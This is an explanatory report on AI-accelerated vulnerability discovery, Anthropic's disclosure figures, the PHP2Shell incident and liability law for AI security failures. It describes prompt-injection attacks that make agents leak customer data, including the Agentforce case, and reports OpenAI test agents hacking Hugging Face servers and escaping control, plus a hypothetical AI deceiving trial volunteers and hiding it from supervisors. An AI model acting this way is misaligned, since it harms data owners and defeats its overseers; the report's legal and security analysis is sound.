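VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, had counted 100,222 new flaws in 2026 by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). A separate count puts the number at 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck says researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*).

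Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of known flaws, but the total has doubled, so the number exploited has also doubled, from roughly 700 to 1,400. Other counts show a smaller increase. Cisco's Talos unit found that the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew 37% faster than a year earlier, while published flaws rose 105% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). These counts use different lists, but all show an increase in exploited flaws, and none shows them growing faster than known flaws. The recent figures may also rise as attackers start exploiting flaws that researchers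 published only last month.

The low share does little to help the people who install updates unless they can tell which flaws attackers will choose. Microsoft published 1,415 security advisories in October, up from about 100 a month before June, and Talos knew of only one flaw among them that attackers had already used. An organisation could reasonably install that fix first, but would still have to guess which of the other 1,414 was most urgent.

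VulnCheck found that in 2025 attackers had exploited about 29% of the flaws on its list of known attacks by the day each flaw was officially published. But organisations typically take three months to patch a flaw that attackers are exploiting, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Vulnerabilities Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (2026).

Releasing a patch can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Google attributes the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly exploiting selected high-risk flaws, and thinks criminals may be using AI more to analyse patches than to discover new flaws. If so, the most dangerous period for many organisations begins when a patch is released.

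### Anthropic's ledger of flaws and fixes

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026, gives software makers and security researchers access to its strongest models so they can find flaws before criminals do. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software for flaws and publishes a running count of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

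| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. The people who maintain the code, often volunteers, produced about 530 patches while more than 3,400 new reports arrived.

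VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much bleaker figure of about 0.6%, based on 217 fixes for 37,966 findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains most of the difference. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, whereas the 629 include every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied. The 37,966 are mostly candidates that nobody outside Anthropic has checked and that haven't been reported to maintainers. Maintainers can't fix flaws they don't know about, so 12% is the better measure of how well they are keeping up. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found through Glasswing and quietly fixed in their own products.

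Not all of the 4,458 unpatched reports describe real dangers. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, analysed 34 of the reports he received and found that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). VulnCheck cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Some of the delay in patching is therefore probably sensible, because a volunteer with 45 reports to read should not treat them all as emergencies.

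More checking before a report goes out seems to help. Cornelißen runs a small project that also uses AI to search for flaws. It verifies each flaw and supplies evidence before contacting the maintainer, and 80% of its 120 reports have led to fixes. Cornelißen has a stake in the comparison, and 15 small projects may not resemble the 680 that Anthropic has contacted. But Anthropic describes human review as its bottleneck. It said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates.

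For reports it sends from January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days to repair a serious flaw before publishing it, and 45 days for other flaws, instead of 90. The main reason, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), is that when one model can find a bug, another increasingly can too, so a flaw is less likely to stay secret for three months. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, and will include a patch with the report where it can.

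The reasoning is sound if attackers are finding the same flaws, but so far VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. Publishing hundreds of unrepaired flaws could help attackers more than pressure on maintainers to repair them helps the attackers' targets, at least where the maintainers are willing but overworked. Anthropic has already let its 90-day deadline pass for some serious flaws without publishing them, which suggests it sees this danger.

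### The PHP emergency of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, researchers using AI found two critical flaws in it, together known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a website's server without logging in. The flaws affected versions going back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012. News of them leaked before the fix was ready, which set off an unusually public race between attackers and defenders.

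The PHP team scheduled its emergency fix for 14:00 UTC on 21 October. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Amazon later found an attempted attack from 17 October in its records, so someone was trying the flaws at least four days before website owners could repair them. The security firm OffSeq runs honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers send them. Its *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates the first suspicious request to about 16 hours before the fix, and a second type of attack to less than two and a half hours after it. Many owners took their sites offline or switched off file uploads while they waited, although one of PHP's developers warned that only updating would solve the problem.

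The feared mass attacks did not come in the following days. OffSeq's first 48 hours of records showed attempted attacks from only nine internet addresses, and its decoys could not show whether the attempts would have worked. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that some attacks had succeeded but found no sign of a large campaign. Six weeks later, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

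That is difficult to settle, because the reaction may be the reason so little happened. The flaws may also have been hard to exploit reliably, or careful attackers may have broken in and stayed quiet. In any case, the episode shows that a frightening flaw in widely used software can be repaired very quickly without a disaster first. But this repair had unusual advantages, since PHP has a skilled team, the fix was an ordinary patch, and the story was in the headlines. A maintainer who receives hundreds of AI-written bug reports a year has no such publicity and perhaps little skilled help.

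### Whether AI speeds repair as much as attack

AI has made finding flaws much easier, which can help attackers or defenders. According to Anthropic, the best models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude found 22 flaws, 14 of them serious, in two weeks of work with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the serious flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox in 2025.

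Defenders have a long-run advantage because any fixed piece of software contains a finite number of flaws. Murphy and Stone draw on earlier work showing that when both sides increase their effort slightly, the attacker tends to benefit, since he needs to find only one flaw the defender missed, but that at high levels of effort the defender may find them all. Talos likewise expects the surge in reports to level off once AI has worked through the old code. However, software keeps changing, and AI now writes much of it, so new flaws will keep appearing.

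The evidence so far is somewhat encouraging for defenders. VulnCheck found in July that attackers had exploited only about 1% of flaws discovered with AI (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). One of its researchers concluded that, for now, AI was helping research more than attacks. But the figure is weak evidence of how well attackers use AI, because they don't publish the flaws they find.

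Speeding up one stage of repair also does little if another is slower. Suppose a maintainer takes 30 days to write a patch and the program's users take another 90 days to install it. If AI cuts the writing to three days, the total falls only from 120 days to 93. An attacker who uses AI to work out the flaw from the patch may need an afternoon instead of two weeks, which leaves nearly the whole 90 days to attack users who haven't installed it. Automatic updates would shorten that period more than better patch-writing would, though a hospital can't let an update restart its equipment at any hour. Many organisations that patch late have weaker reasons, such as having nobody responsible for patching.

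A company can use AI to try prompt injection attacks on its own agents before criminals do, and to find which permissions would cause the most harm. It then has to decide whether to remove those permissions. Changing the setting can take minutes, but it makes the product less useful, and better patch-writing won't change that.

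## When the prospect of damages makes a company take care

Restricting an AI agent makes it less useful, so a company has little financial reason to do it for other people's benefit unless it expects to pay for their losses. Economists have worked out in some detail when that expectation is enough to make a company careful.

### The Hand formula

Negligence law requires reasonable care, which is a vague standard. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand gave it a more exact meaning in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. A precaution is due, he reasoned, if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

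*B < P × L*

The comparison works best when made for one precaution at a time, with P as the amount by which that precaution lowers the probability. Suppose a payroll company uses an AI agent to send wages, and an attacker who hijacked it could steal $10 million from the workers. The company can limit which accounts the agent may pay, then add monitoring, then outside audits. Each row of the table includes the precautions in the rows above it.

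| Precautions | Cost per year | Chance of theft per year | Expected harm | Company's total under negligence | Company's total under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Payment limits | $100,000 | 4% | $400,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Monitoring | $300,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Audits | $350,000 | 0.9% | $90,000 | $350,000 | $440,000 |

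Monitoring costs the company $200,000 and prevents $300,000 in expected harm, so reasonable care includes it. Audits cost $50,000 and prevent only $10,000 in expected harm, so a company that skips them isn't negligent.

### Negligence compared with strict liability

Both rules lead the company to choose monitoring, because its own total cost is lowest with that option. The remaining $100,000 of expected harm falls on the workers under negligence, since the company took reasonable care, and on the company under strict liability, since it must pay for any theft.

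That difference affects whether the company uses the agent at all. Suppose the agent saves it $350,000 a year before security costs. Under negligence, the company gains $50,000 by running the agent with monitoring. But the agent's full cost, including harm to the workers, is $400,000, so society loses $50,000. Under strict liability, the company would bear that loss itself if it ran the agent, so it would switch the agent off.

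*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares strict liability with negligence, assuming that companies are risk-neutral and that courts cost nothing to run. In a negligence case, a court could ask whether an activity was worth its danger, but it rarely does. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was necessary or a lighter car would have done. Likewise, a court hearing a negligence suit over an AI test would probably examine how the developer monitored the test, not whether the developer should have run it.

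Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that strict liability gives developers a reason to invent better precautions, whereas negligence only requires them to adopt established ones. A victim suing for negligence also has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make a model fully reliable. This is less of a problem for many security failures, because the victim can point to an agent that had permissions it didn't need or an alert that staff ignored.

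Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability would duplicate insurance that potential victims already have. If the extra insurance costs them more than the added safety is worth, the rule harms the people it is meant to protect. This objection is strongest for injuries that ordinary health insurance covers, and weaker when an agent wrecks a small company's server, because the company may have no policy that covers the damage.

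### Shavell's four conditions

Lawsuits and safety rules are alternative ways of controlling the same danger. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer will be sued, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, so it works well when the company knows more than officials do. Frontier developers usually know their own models best, but many deployers know less about prompt injection than a government security agency does. A travel agency that has never heard of the attack won't weigh a defence against the damages it might owe, however large they are.

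Ability to pay varies just as much. A large developer could compensate the victims of an ordinary data theft but not those of an attack that did $200 billion in damage. A start-up might be unable to compensate the victims in either case.

The threat of damages is weaker in AI security because victims are often unlikely to sue. Even a fraud victim who can trace the fraud to a data leak may have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that if an attacker uses an AI model to write malicious software, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The model's developer then has little reason to fear a suit from that victim.

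Liability tends to cost less to administer than regulation, because courts act only when somebody sues, while inspectors have to visit careful companies too. This advantage is considerable when many thousands of businesses deploy AI agents. It is much smaller for frontier developers, because there are only a few of them to inspect and a single lawsuit might require experts to reconstruct what hundreds of agents did.

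Shavell concluded that liability works well for ordinary accidents and that serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. By his criteria, a fraudulent payment by a bank's AI assistant looks like an ordinary accident, at least if the customer can tell what happened. A large attack by a frontier developer's agents looks more like a serious hazard, such as a toxic leak. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell found that neither tool alone reduces risk by the right amount and that using both is generally better. This supports Amodei's view that companies that comply with safety rules should still be open to lawsuits.

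### Companies that cannot pay

Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets runs tests that have a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage to other people. The expected harm is $10 million a year. A precaution that removes the danger costs $5 million a year, so the Hand formula requires it. But the developer can lose only its $1 billion, so its expected liability is $1 million a year. Skipping the precaution therefore saves the developer $4 million a year on average.

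The developer would make the right choice with any assets over $5 billion, not just with $10 billion, because its expected liability would then exceed the cost of the precaution. Even with $1 billion, it would buy a precaution that cost less than $1 million. Limited assets therefore do the most harm when precautions are expensive.

They also remove the developer's reason to contain the damage. If the developer could halve the harm to $5 billion, the expected harm to the public would fall by $5 million a year, but the developer would gain nothing because it would go bankrupt either way. This is a particular problem for AI agents, because containing the damage is a large part of the defence against prompt injection.

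In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) describes a small effect in the other direction. Victims can't later claim money that a company has already spent on precautions, so bankruptcy partly subsidises those precautions. But with a 0.1% chance of disaster, the subsidy on a $5 million precaution is worth at most $5,000. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, also cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence that companies took too little care when they could not pay damages. One of these studies, on oil and gas drilling, found that compulsory insurance could improve outcomes.

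### Victims who do not sue

A company also takes too little care if it expects to escape some of the lawsuits. Suppose each leak costs its victim $1 million, but only one victim in five sues successfully. The company expects to pay $200,000 per leak, so it won't spend $500,000 to prevent one. Damages would have to be $5 million, five times the harm, to bring the expected payment back to $1 million. The general rule is:

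*damages = harm ÷ probability of having to pay*

The legal scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued for calculating punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation, this way. Courts have not adopted the idea, as Weil acknowledged in the AXRP interview. The multiplier would also increase the reward for hiding a failure. A court could counter this by leaving it out when a company promptly told its victims about the failure, since they are then much more likely to sue.

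The multiplier can't help much if the company lacks the money. If the developer with $1 billion caused $400 million in damage and had a one-in-five chance of paying, the correct award would be $2 billion, twice what it owns.

### Weil's proposal

Weil wants companies to pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. He proposes combining punitive damages, strict liability and compulsory insurance, and was still advocating all three in Harvard Law School's February 2026 talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

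His example is an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and conceals this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, at a cost of $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the 100 plaintiffs, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

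In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), a formula determines each plaintiff's share:

*S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)*

S is the plaintiff's punitive damages, and N is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for, here $2 billion. CP is the plaintiff's compensation and CT is the total expected harm that courts could compensate, so CP ÷ CT is one hundredth in the example. EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if halving the expected injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if it would cut that risk by only 10%. EA is the average EP across all the harms that courts could compensate.

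The last ratio is meant to stop developers from limiting their damages by training a model to avoid small, embarrassing failures while leaving the larger danger unaddressed. For an injury with half the average connection to catastrophe, a company would pay $10 million in punitive damages instead of $20 million.

US courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and Weil thinks they could extend it to training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable abilities. Compulsory insurance would cover damage beyond a company's own assets, and the required amount would rise with the model's dangerous capabilities. Weil put the usual limit of existing policies at around $10 billion. Punitive damages would address the risk of losses larger than insurers would agree to cover.

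Insurance could correct the developer's incentive in the earlier example. If the $1 billion developer had to insure against the full $10 billion loss, the premium would be at least $10 million a year. The $5 million precaution would then pay for itself, provided the insurer could verify it and reduced the premium accordingly.

### Objections to the proposal

US courts generally allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. Weil's example requires punitive damages of 200 times the compensation. At nine times, the plaintiffs would receive $90 million between them for a risk with an expected cost of $2 billion. Weil thinks courts could change the law but doesn't expect them to, so he looks to legislatures. He concedes that when legislatures change liability law, they almost always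 make suing harder.

A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. If it put the chance at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. At 2%, the award would rise to $20 billion. Experts could easily disagree by that much. After the Hugging Face breach, a witness who shared Amodei's fear of an internet-wide botnet would give a very different figure from one who agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor.

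Weil replies that juries needn't be accurate as long as their errors aren't biased, because companies respond to the award they expect on average. He adds that regulators have to judge the same risk earlier, with less information. I think his second point is better.

Errors in damage awards don't cancel out when a company can go bankrupt. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion is equally likely to face an award of nothing or of $4 billion. The average award is $2 billion, but the developer would pay only $1 billion on average.

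Trout (*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, 2024) doubts that such noisy awards would make developers more careful, and suggests that developers might prefer to spend the money on better lawyers. He proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on regular surveys of experts about the risk. Developers would pay the fee even if no smaller accident had happened first, but its size would still depend on estimates of the same uncertain danger. Trout acknowledges that his survey method needs more testing.

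The hardest harms to deter are those after which no court could collect damages, such as a catastrophe that destroyed the legal system. Weil's punitive damages can deter these only if smaller, related failures are likely to come first. The $2 billion award in his example would be enough only if the clinical trial case were certain to arise. If it had a 10% chance, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Full deterrence would require a $20 billion award, which might bankrupt the company.

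Weil accepts that his scheme would work poorly if such warnings are rare. He also notes that developers may be unable to keep out hackers working for a foreign state, however much they would owe after a breach. He suggests security rules and direct government help for that danger.

### Deterrence before a verdict

A company decides how much to spend on security before it knows whether anyone will sue, so its decision depends on the expected cost of a lawsuit. If the threat is credible enough, the company may take enough care that no case ever arises. Liability can therefore work much faster than the courts. A distant payment carries less weight, however. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $10 million due in five years counts for about $6.2 million today.

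Legislation can quickly lead companies to expect liability because it states the rule before anyone is hurt. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) explains that courts have to wait for a suitable case before they can announce a policy. Until then, a company may act early if it expects a judge to apply strict liability, but it will not if it considers the idea far-fetched.

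*Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) showed that uncertainty about the law can lead companies to take too little care or too much. A careless company may hope to escape liability, which weakens deterrence. But a company that is already careful may add precautions to reduce its chance of losing in court, even if they do little for safety.

The payroll company could take too little care or too much, depending on how courts decide cases. Suppose that after a theft it would lose 30% of lawsuits if it had payment limits and 10% if it also had monitoring. Including expected damages, its total annual cost would be $220,000 with payment limits alone and $310,000 with monitoring added, so it would stop at payment limits and take too little care. If courts were stricter, it might always lose with payment limits alone, lose 60% of the time with monitoring, and never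 lose with audits. Its total annual cost would then be $360,000 with monitoring and $350,000 with audits, so it would buy audits that aren't worth their cost to society.

A company that fears a court's mistake could ruin it may also abandon a useful product. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that regulation which shields companies from lawsuits can be efficient when an activity's benefit to society exceeds the harm that lax precautions could cause. This is a reasonable argument for protecting a medical AI system that meets a good standard, but a much weaker one for protecting an agent whose worst failures nobody understands well enough to write such a standard.

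Clearer standards would reduce the uncertainty without giving companies immunity. Weil told AXRP that failing to follow NIST's standards would be evidence of negligence, but not conclusive proof. The voluntary federal guidance of October 2026 could therefore influence companies before any law makes it compulsory. A developer that gives a test agent unrestricted internet access would have to explain to a jury why it ignored published advice. But Schwarcz and Wolff warn that companies may respond to liability with symbolic safeguards that help them in court but do little for security. One example would be a monitoring system whose output nobody reads, and a jury might need the company's internal records to discover that.

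## Who can be sued for an AI security failure, and how long it takes

Suppose a furniture retailer uses an AI agent for customer support, and the agent can look up any customer's orders and send email. An attacker submits a complaint containing hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and emails him the records of 50,000 customers. The retailer rents the model from a developer and connects it to the customer database with another company's software (the tool). A customer could in principle sue the retailer, the developer or the tool supplier.

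In 2025 researchers at the security firm Noma showed that instructions hidden in the description field of a sales enquiry form could make Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building company agents, send out customer data. Salesforce had limited its agents to a list of trusted web addresses, but one had expired, and the researchers bought it for $5. Salesforce closed the gap that September.

### Suing the company that deployed the agent

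The retailer is the obvious defendant because it collected the records and gave the agent access to them. But a customer who sues it in the United States faces several obstacles.

A plaintiff in a US federal court must have a concrete injury to have standing, which is the right to bring a case. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists. It had sent reports on only 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the Supreme Court let only those people claim damages for the false reports. The retailer's customers are in a stronger position because a thief has their data, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether theft is enough if nobody has misused the data yet. State courts set their own standing rules, and some are more lenient.

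The customer must also prove causation, which means showing that the retailer's leak probably caused her loss. Suppose a criminal opens a credit card in her name using details that four companies, including the retailer, have each leaked. If each leak is equally likely to be the source, there is a 25% chance that it was the retailer's. She could therefore lose against all four companies even though one of them caused her loss.

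Many states also apply the economic loss rule, which bars negligence claims for purely financial losses, with no injury or property damage. The rule exists partly because a single mistake can cost an almost unlimited number of strangers money, and partly because businesses can divide such risks between them by contract. Neither reason applies particularly well to a customer who clicked "accept" to buy a sofa, and some courts have allowed negligence claims by data-breach victims. In 2018, for example, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let employees of the hospital group UPMC sue it for negligence over stolen personal data, although their losses were financial.

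The retailer's terms of sale may require customers to take disputes to private arbitration individually. Few people will do that over a $40 loss. Law firms sometimes respond by filing thousands of arbitration claims at once, which can leave the company owing large fees. People who never agreed to the terms, such as someone who received a sofa as a gift, can usually still go to court.

Some statutes remove several of these obstacles. California lets consumers claim between $107 and $799 each, without proving a financial loss, when a business's failure to take reasonable security measures leads to the theft of certain unencrypted data, such as medical information or a card number with its security code. If all 50,000 customers were Californians with such data in their records, the minimum total would be $5.35 million, which would give lawyers a reason to bring the case and the retailer an incentive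 to settle.

### Passing the loss to the developer or the tool supplier

The retailer might try to recover its losses from the developer, but their contract will probably cap the amount. Suppliers of software and AI models commonly limit their liability to what the customer paid them in the previous 12 months. If the retailer pays $60,000 a year for the model and the leak costs it $4 million, it could recover at most 1.5% of its loss under such a cap.

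The contract may even require the customer to cover the developer's costs. According to the newsletter secureagentics, Anthropic's terms make the customer responsible for deciding whether the model's output suits its purpose, and require the customer to indemnify Anthropic, or cover its costs, when someone brings a claim over the customer's use of that output. So if the retailer's customers sued the developer directly, the retailer might have to pay for the developer's defence. The newsletter also describes a chief executive who assumed that his company could recover its losses from the model's provider if an agent went wrong.

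UK data protection law also puts the duty on the deployer. The retailer decides why and how to process its customers' data, so it is the "controller" and has to report the breach. The UK's data protection regulator has acknowledged that leaving governance to end users is "unlikely to be workable in all cases", and has suggested that suppliers may eventually have to build in stronger controls. secureagentics expects this change to come slowly, and probably only after a few well-publicised incidents.

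Customers have no contract with the developer, so its liability cap does not bind them. But they would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and failed to take some reasonable precaution. That is hard when the flaw is prompt injection, which no developer knows how to eliminate. The developer can also point out that it warned the retailer of the danger and the retailer still let the agent email strangers. Customers may have a stronger case against the tool supplier if it made an ordinary mistake, like the expired address in the Salesforce case, because they can say exactly what it should have done.

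### Delta's suit against CrowdStrike

The best-known test of a liability cap in security software is a dispute between Delta Air Lines and the security company CrowdStrike, which doesn't involve AI. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta cancelled some 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike replied that the contract limited its liability to an amount in the "single-digit millions", which is less than 2% of what Delta claims to have lost.

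Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia that October. It alleges gross negligence because Georgia courts generally won't enforce a liability cap in such cases. Gross negligence there means failing to take even slight care, and Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the fault by testing the update on a single computer. Delta also alleges computer trespass, saying that CrowdStrike changed Delta's computers even though Delta had switched off automatic updates. CrowdStrike blames Delta for the length of the disruption, noting that other airlines recovered faster.

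In May 2025, ten months after the outage, the judge let Delta's gross negligence and trespass claims go ahead, along with part of a fraud claim. CrowdStrike had argued that the economic loss rule limited Delta to claims under its contract. The ruling allowed Delta to try to prove its case but did not decide whether the cap would hold.

The same argument would be harder for the retailer to make. A developer that trains its models to resist prompt injection and publishes the results has taken more than slight care, even if the attack works. The argument would be stronger if the developer had seen the attack succeed in testing and told nobody, or had released an update without testing it.

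A federal judge in Texas dismissed a suit by Delta passengers against CrowdStrike, ruling that the law deregulating US airlines pre-empted their claims. The liability cap did not apply to the passengers because they had no contract with CrowdStrike.

### LASST's claims over the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face owned the servers that OpenAI's agents entered, so it has the most straightforward claim. It had not sued when Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the public interest law group, filed its case in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, who thinks Hugging Face has "structural reasons" for doing nothing. Hugging Face's direct losses were modest and it worked closely with OpenAI on the investigation, so it may have seen little to gain from suing.

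LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else to. That law lets the owner of a computer sue for damages. LASST doesn't own any of the computers, so it relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over business practices that break other laws. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property as a result of the practice.

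To meet that requirement, LASST says its staff diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects to brief regulators, campaigners and the public about the breach. LASST can cite a 2023 case in which California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna after the association's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to one of Aetna's policies. OpenAI could answer that briefing people about AI dangers is LASST's ordinary work, so the breach didn't divert its staff from other work.

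The word "knowingly" may cause more difficulty. According to Lotz, the complaint alleges that the agents knew they lacked permission and that OpenAI's staff caused the access with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Some agents described the attack as unethical in their written reasoning, but a court would have to decide whether an agent can know something in the legal sense and whether its knowledge counts as the company's. The evidence about staff is easier to interpret but less damning. They knew in early July that agents had taken over an internal service, and they restarted the tests two days after shutting it down. That is good evidence of carelessness, but it doesn't show that anyone expected an attack on Hugging Face.

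LASST also calls OpenAI's conduct unfair because it left outsiders to bear the consequences of decisions such as disabling the agents' safeguards and giving the agents tasks they could not solve as intended. LASST is asking for an injunction rather than damages. Much of what the injunction would forbid is already illegal, but a company that breaks a court order could be held in contempt, and contempt proceedings are usually faster than a new lawsuit.

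### California's law against blaming the AI

LASST expects OpenAI to argue that the agents did the hacking on their own. Under AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law would apply to both the retailer and the model's developer.

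The law does not make companies liable for everything their AI does. A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. The retailer, for example, could blame the attacker, the developer and the tool supplier. A customer suing for negligence would also have to show that the retailer took too little care.

AB 316 may help LASST less than it would help Hugging Face. It doesn't attribute an agent's knowledge to its developer. It also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and LASST's harm is lost staff time. Without the law, however, OpenAI could have tried to treat the agents as strangers who had broken in, and a court might have taken years to reject that argument.

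### California's public nuisance and deception claims

Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that California's November 2026 suit appears to be the first by a US state over the attack. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, doesn't need to show that his office lost anything. His two main claims are public nuisance and unfair competition, and the second rests largely on deception.

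A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean air or a usable road. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the internet. The state can bring this claim without identifying each victim or tracing each loss, so it avoids most of the obstacles the retailer's customers face. If the state wins, the court can order OpenAI to remove the danger, which is called abatement.

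OpenAI can argue that there is nothing left to abate, because it has ended the tests and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta's best answer is that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint does not establish how serious most of those events were. In it, Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide the details and of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the case survives, the state can use the court's power to obtain those details.

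Public nuisance claims can take nearly two decades to resolve. Santa Clara County sued the makers of lead paint in 2000, and other California cities and counties later joined. A judge awarded them $1.15 billion in 2014, an appeals court narrowed the award in 2017, and in 2019 the companies agreed to pay $305 million for the removal of old paint.

The deception claim is more conventional because the state can prove it by comparing OpenAI's statements with its records, without settling any new question about AI agents. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models in secure environments with constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. However, a company can most simply avoid misleading the public about its security by promising less, which would not protect Hugging Face.

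Civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law can reach $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The maximum would be $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI, if the court counted only the 80 losses of control, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misleading communications to users. In a case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants, California's courts counted misleading marketing materials and imposed about $302 million in penalties. California filed that suit in 2016 and won the appeal in 2022.

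| Suit | Main legal theory | What the plaintiff wants | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASST v. OpenAI | Unauthorised computer access, through the Unfair Competition Law | Injunctions | Showing its own loss and OpenAI's knowledge |
| California v. OpenAI | Public nuisance and deception | Changed practices, penalties and surrender of profits | Showing that the danger continues and that the public was misled |
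| Four nonprofits v. five developers | Unfair Competition Law | An injunction | Showing a loss connected to each developer |

The suit by four nonprofits partly addresses OpenAI's objection that California is singling it out. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated 12 November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. LASST is among the plaintiffs' lawyers. An order against all five companies would make it harder for a competitor to gain by being careless, but the plaintiffs would have to prove more.

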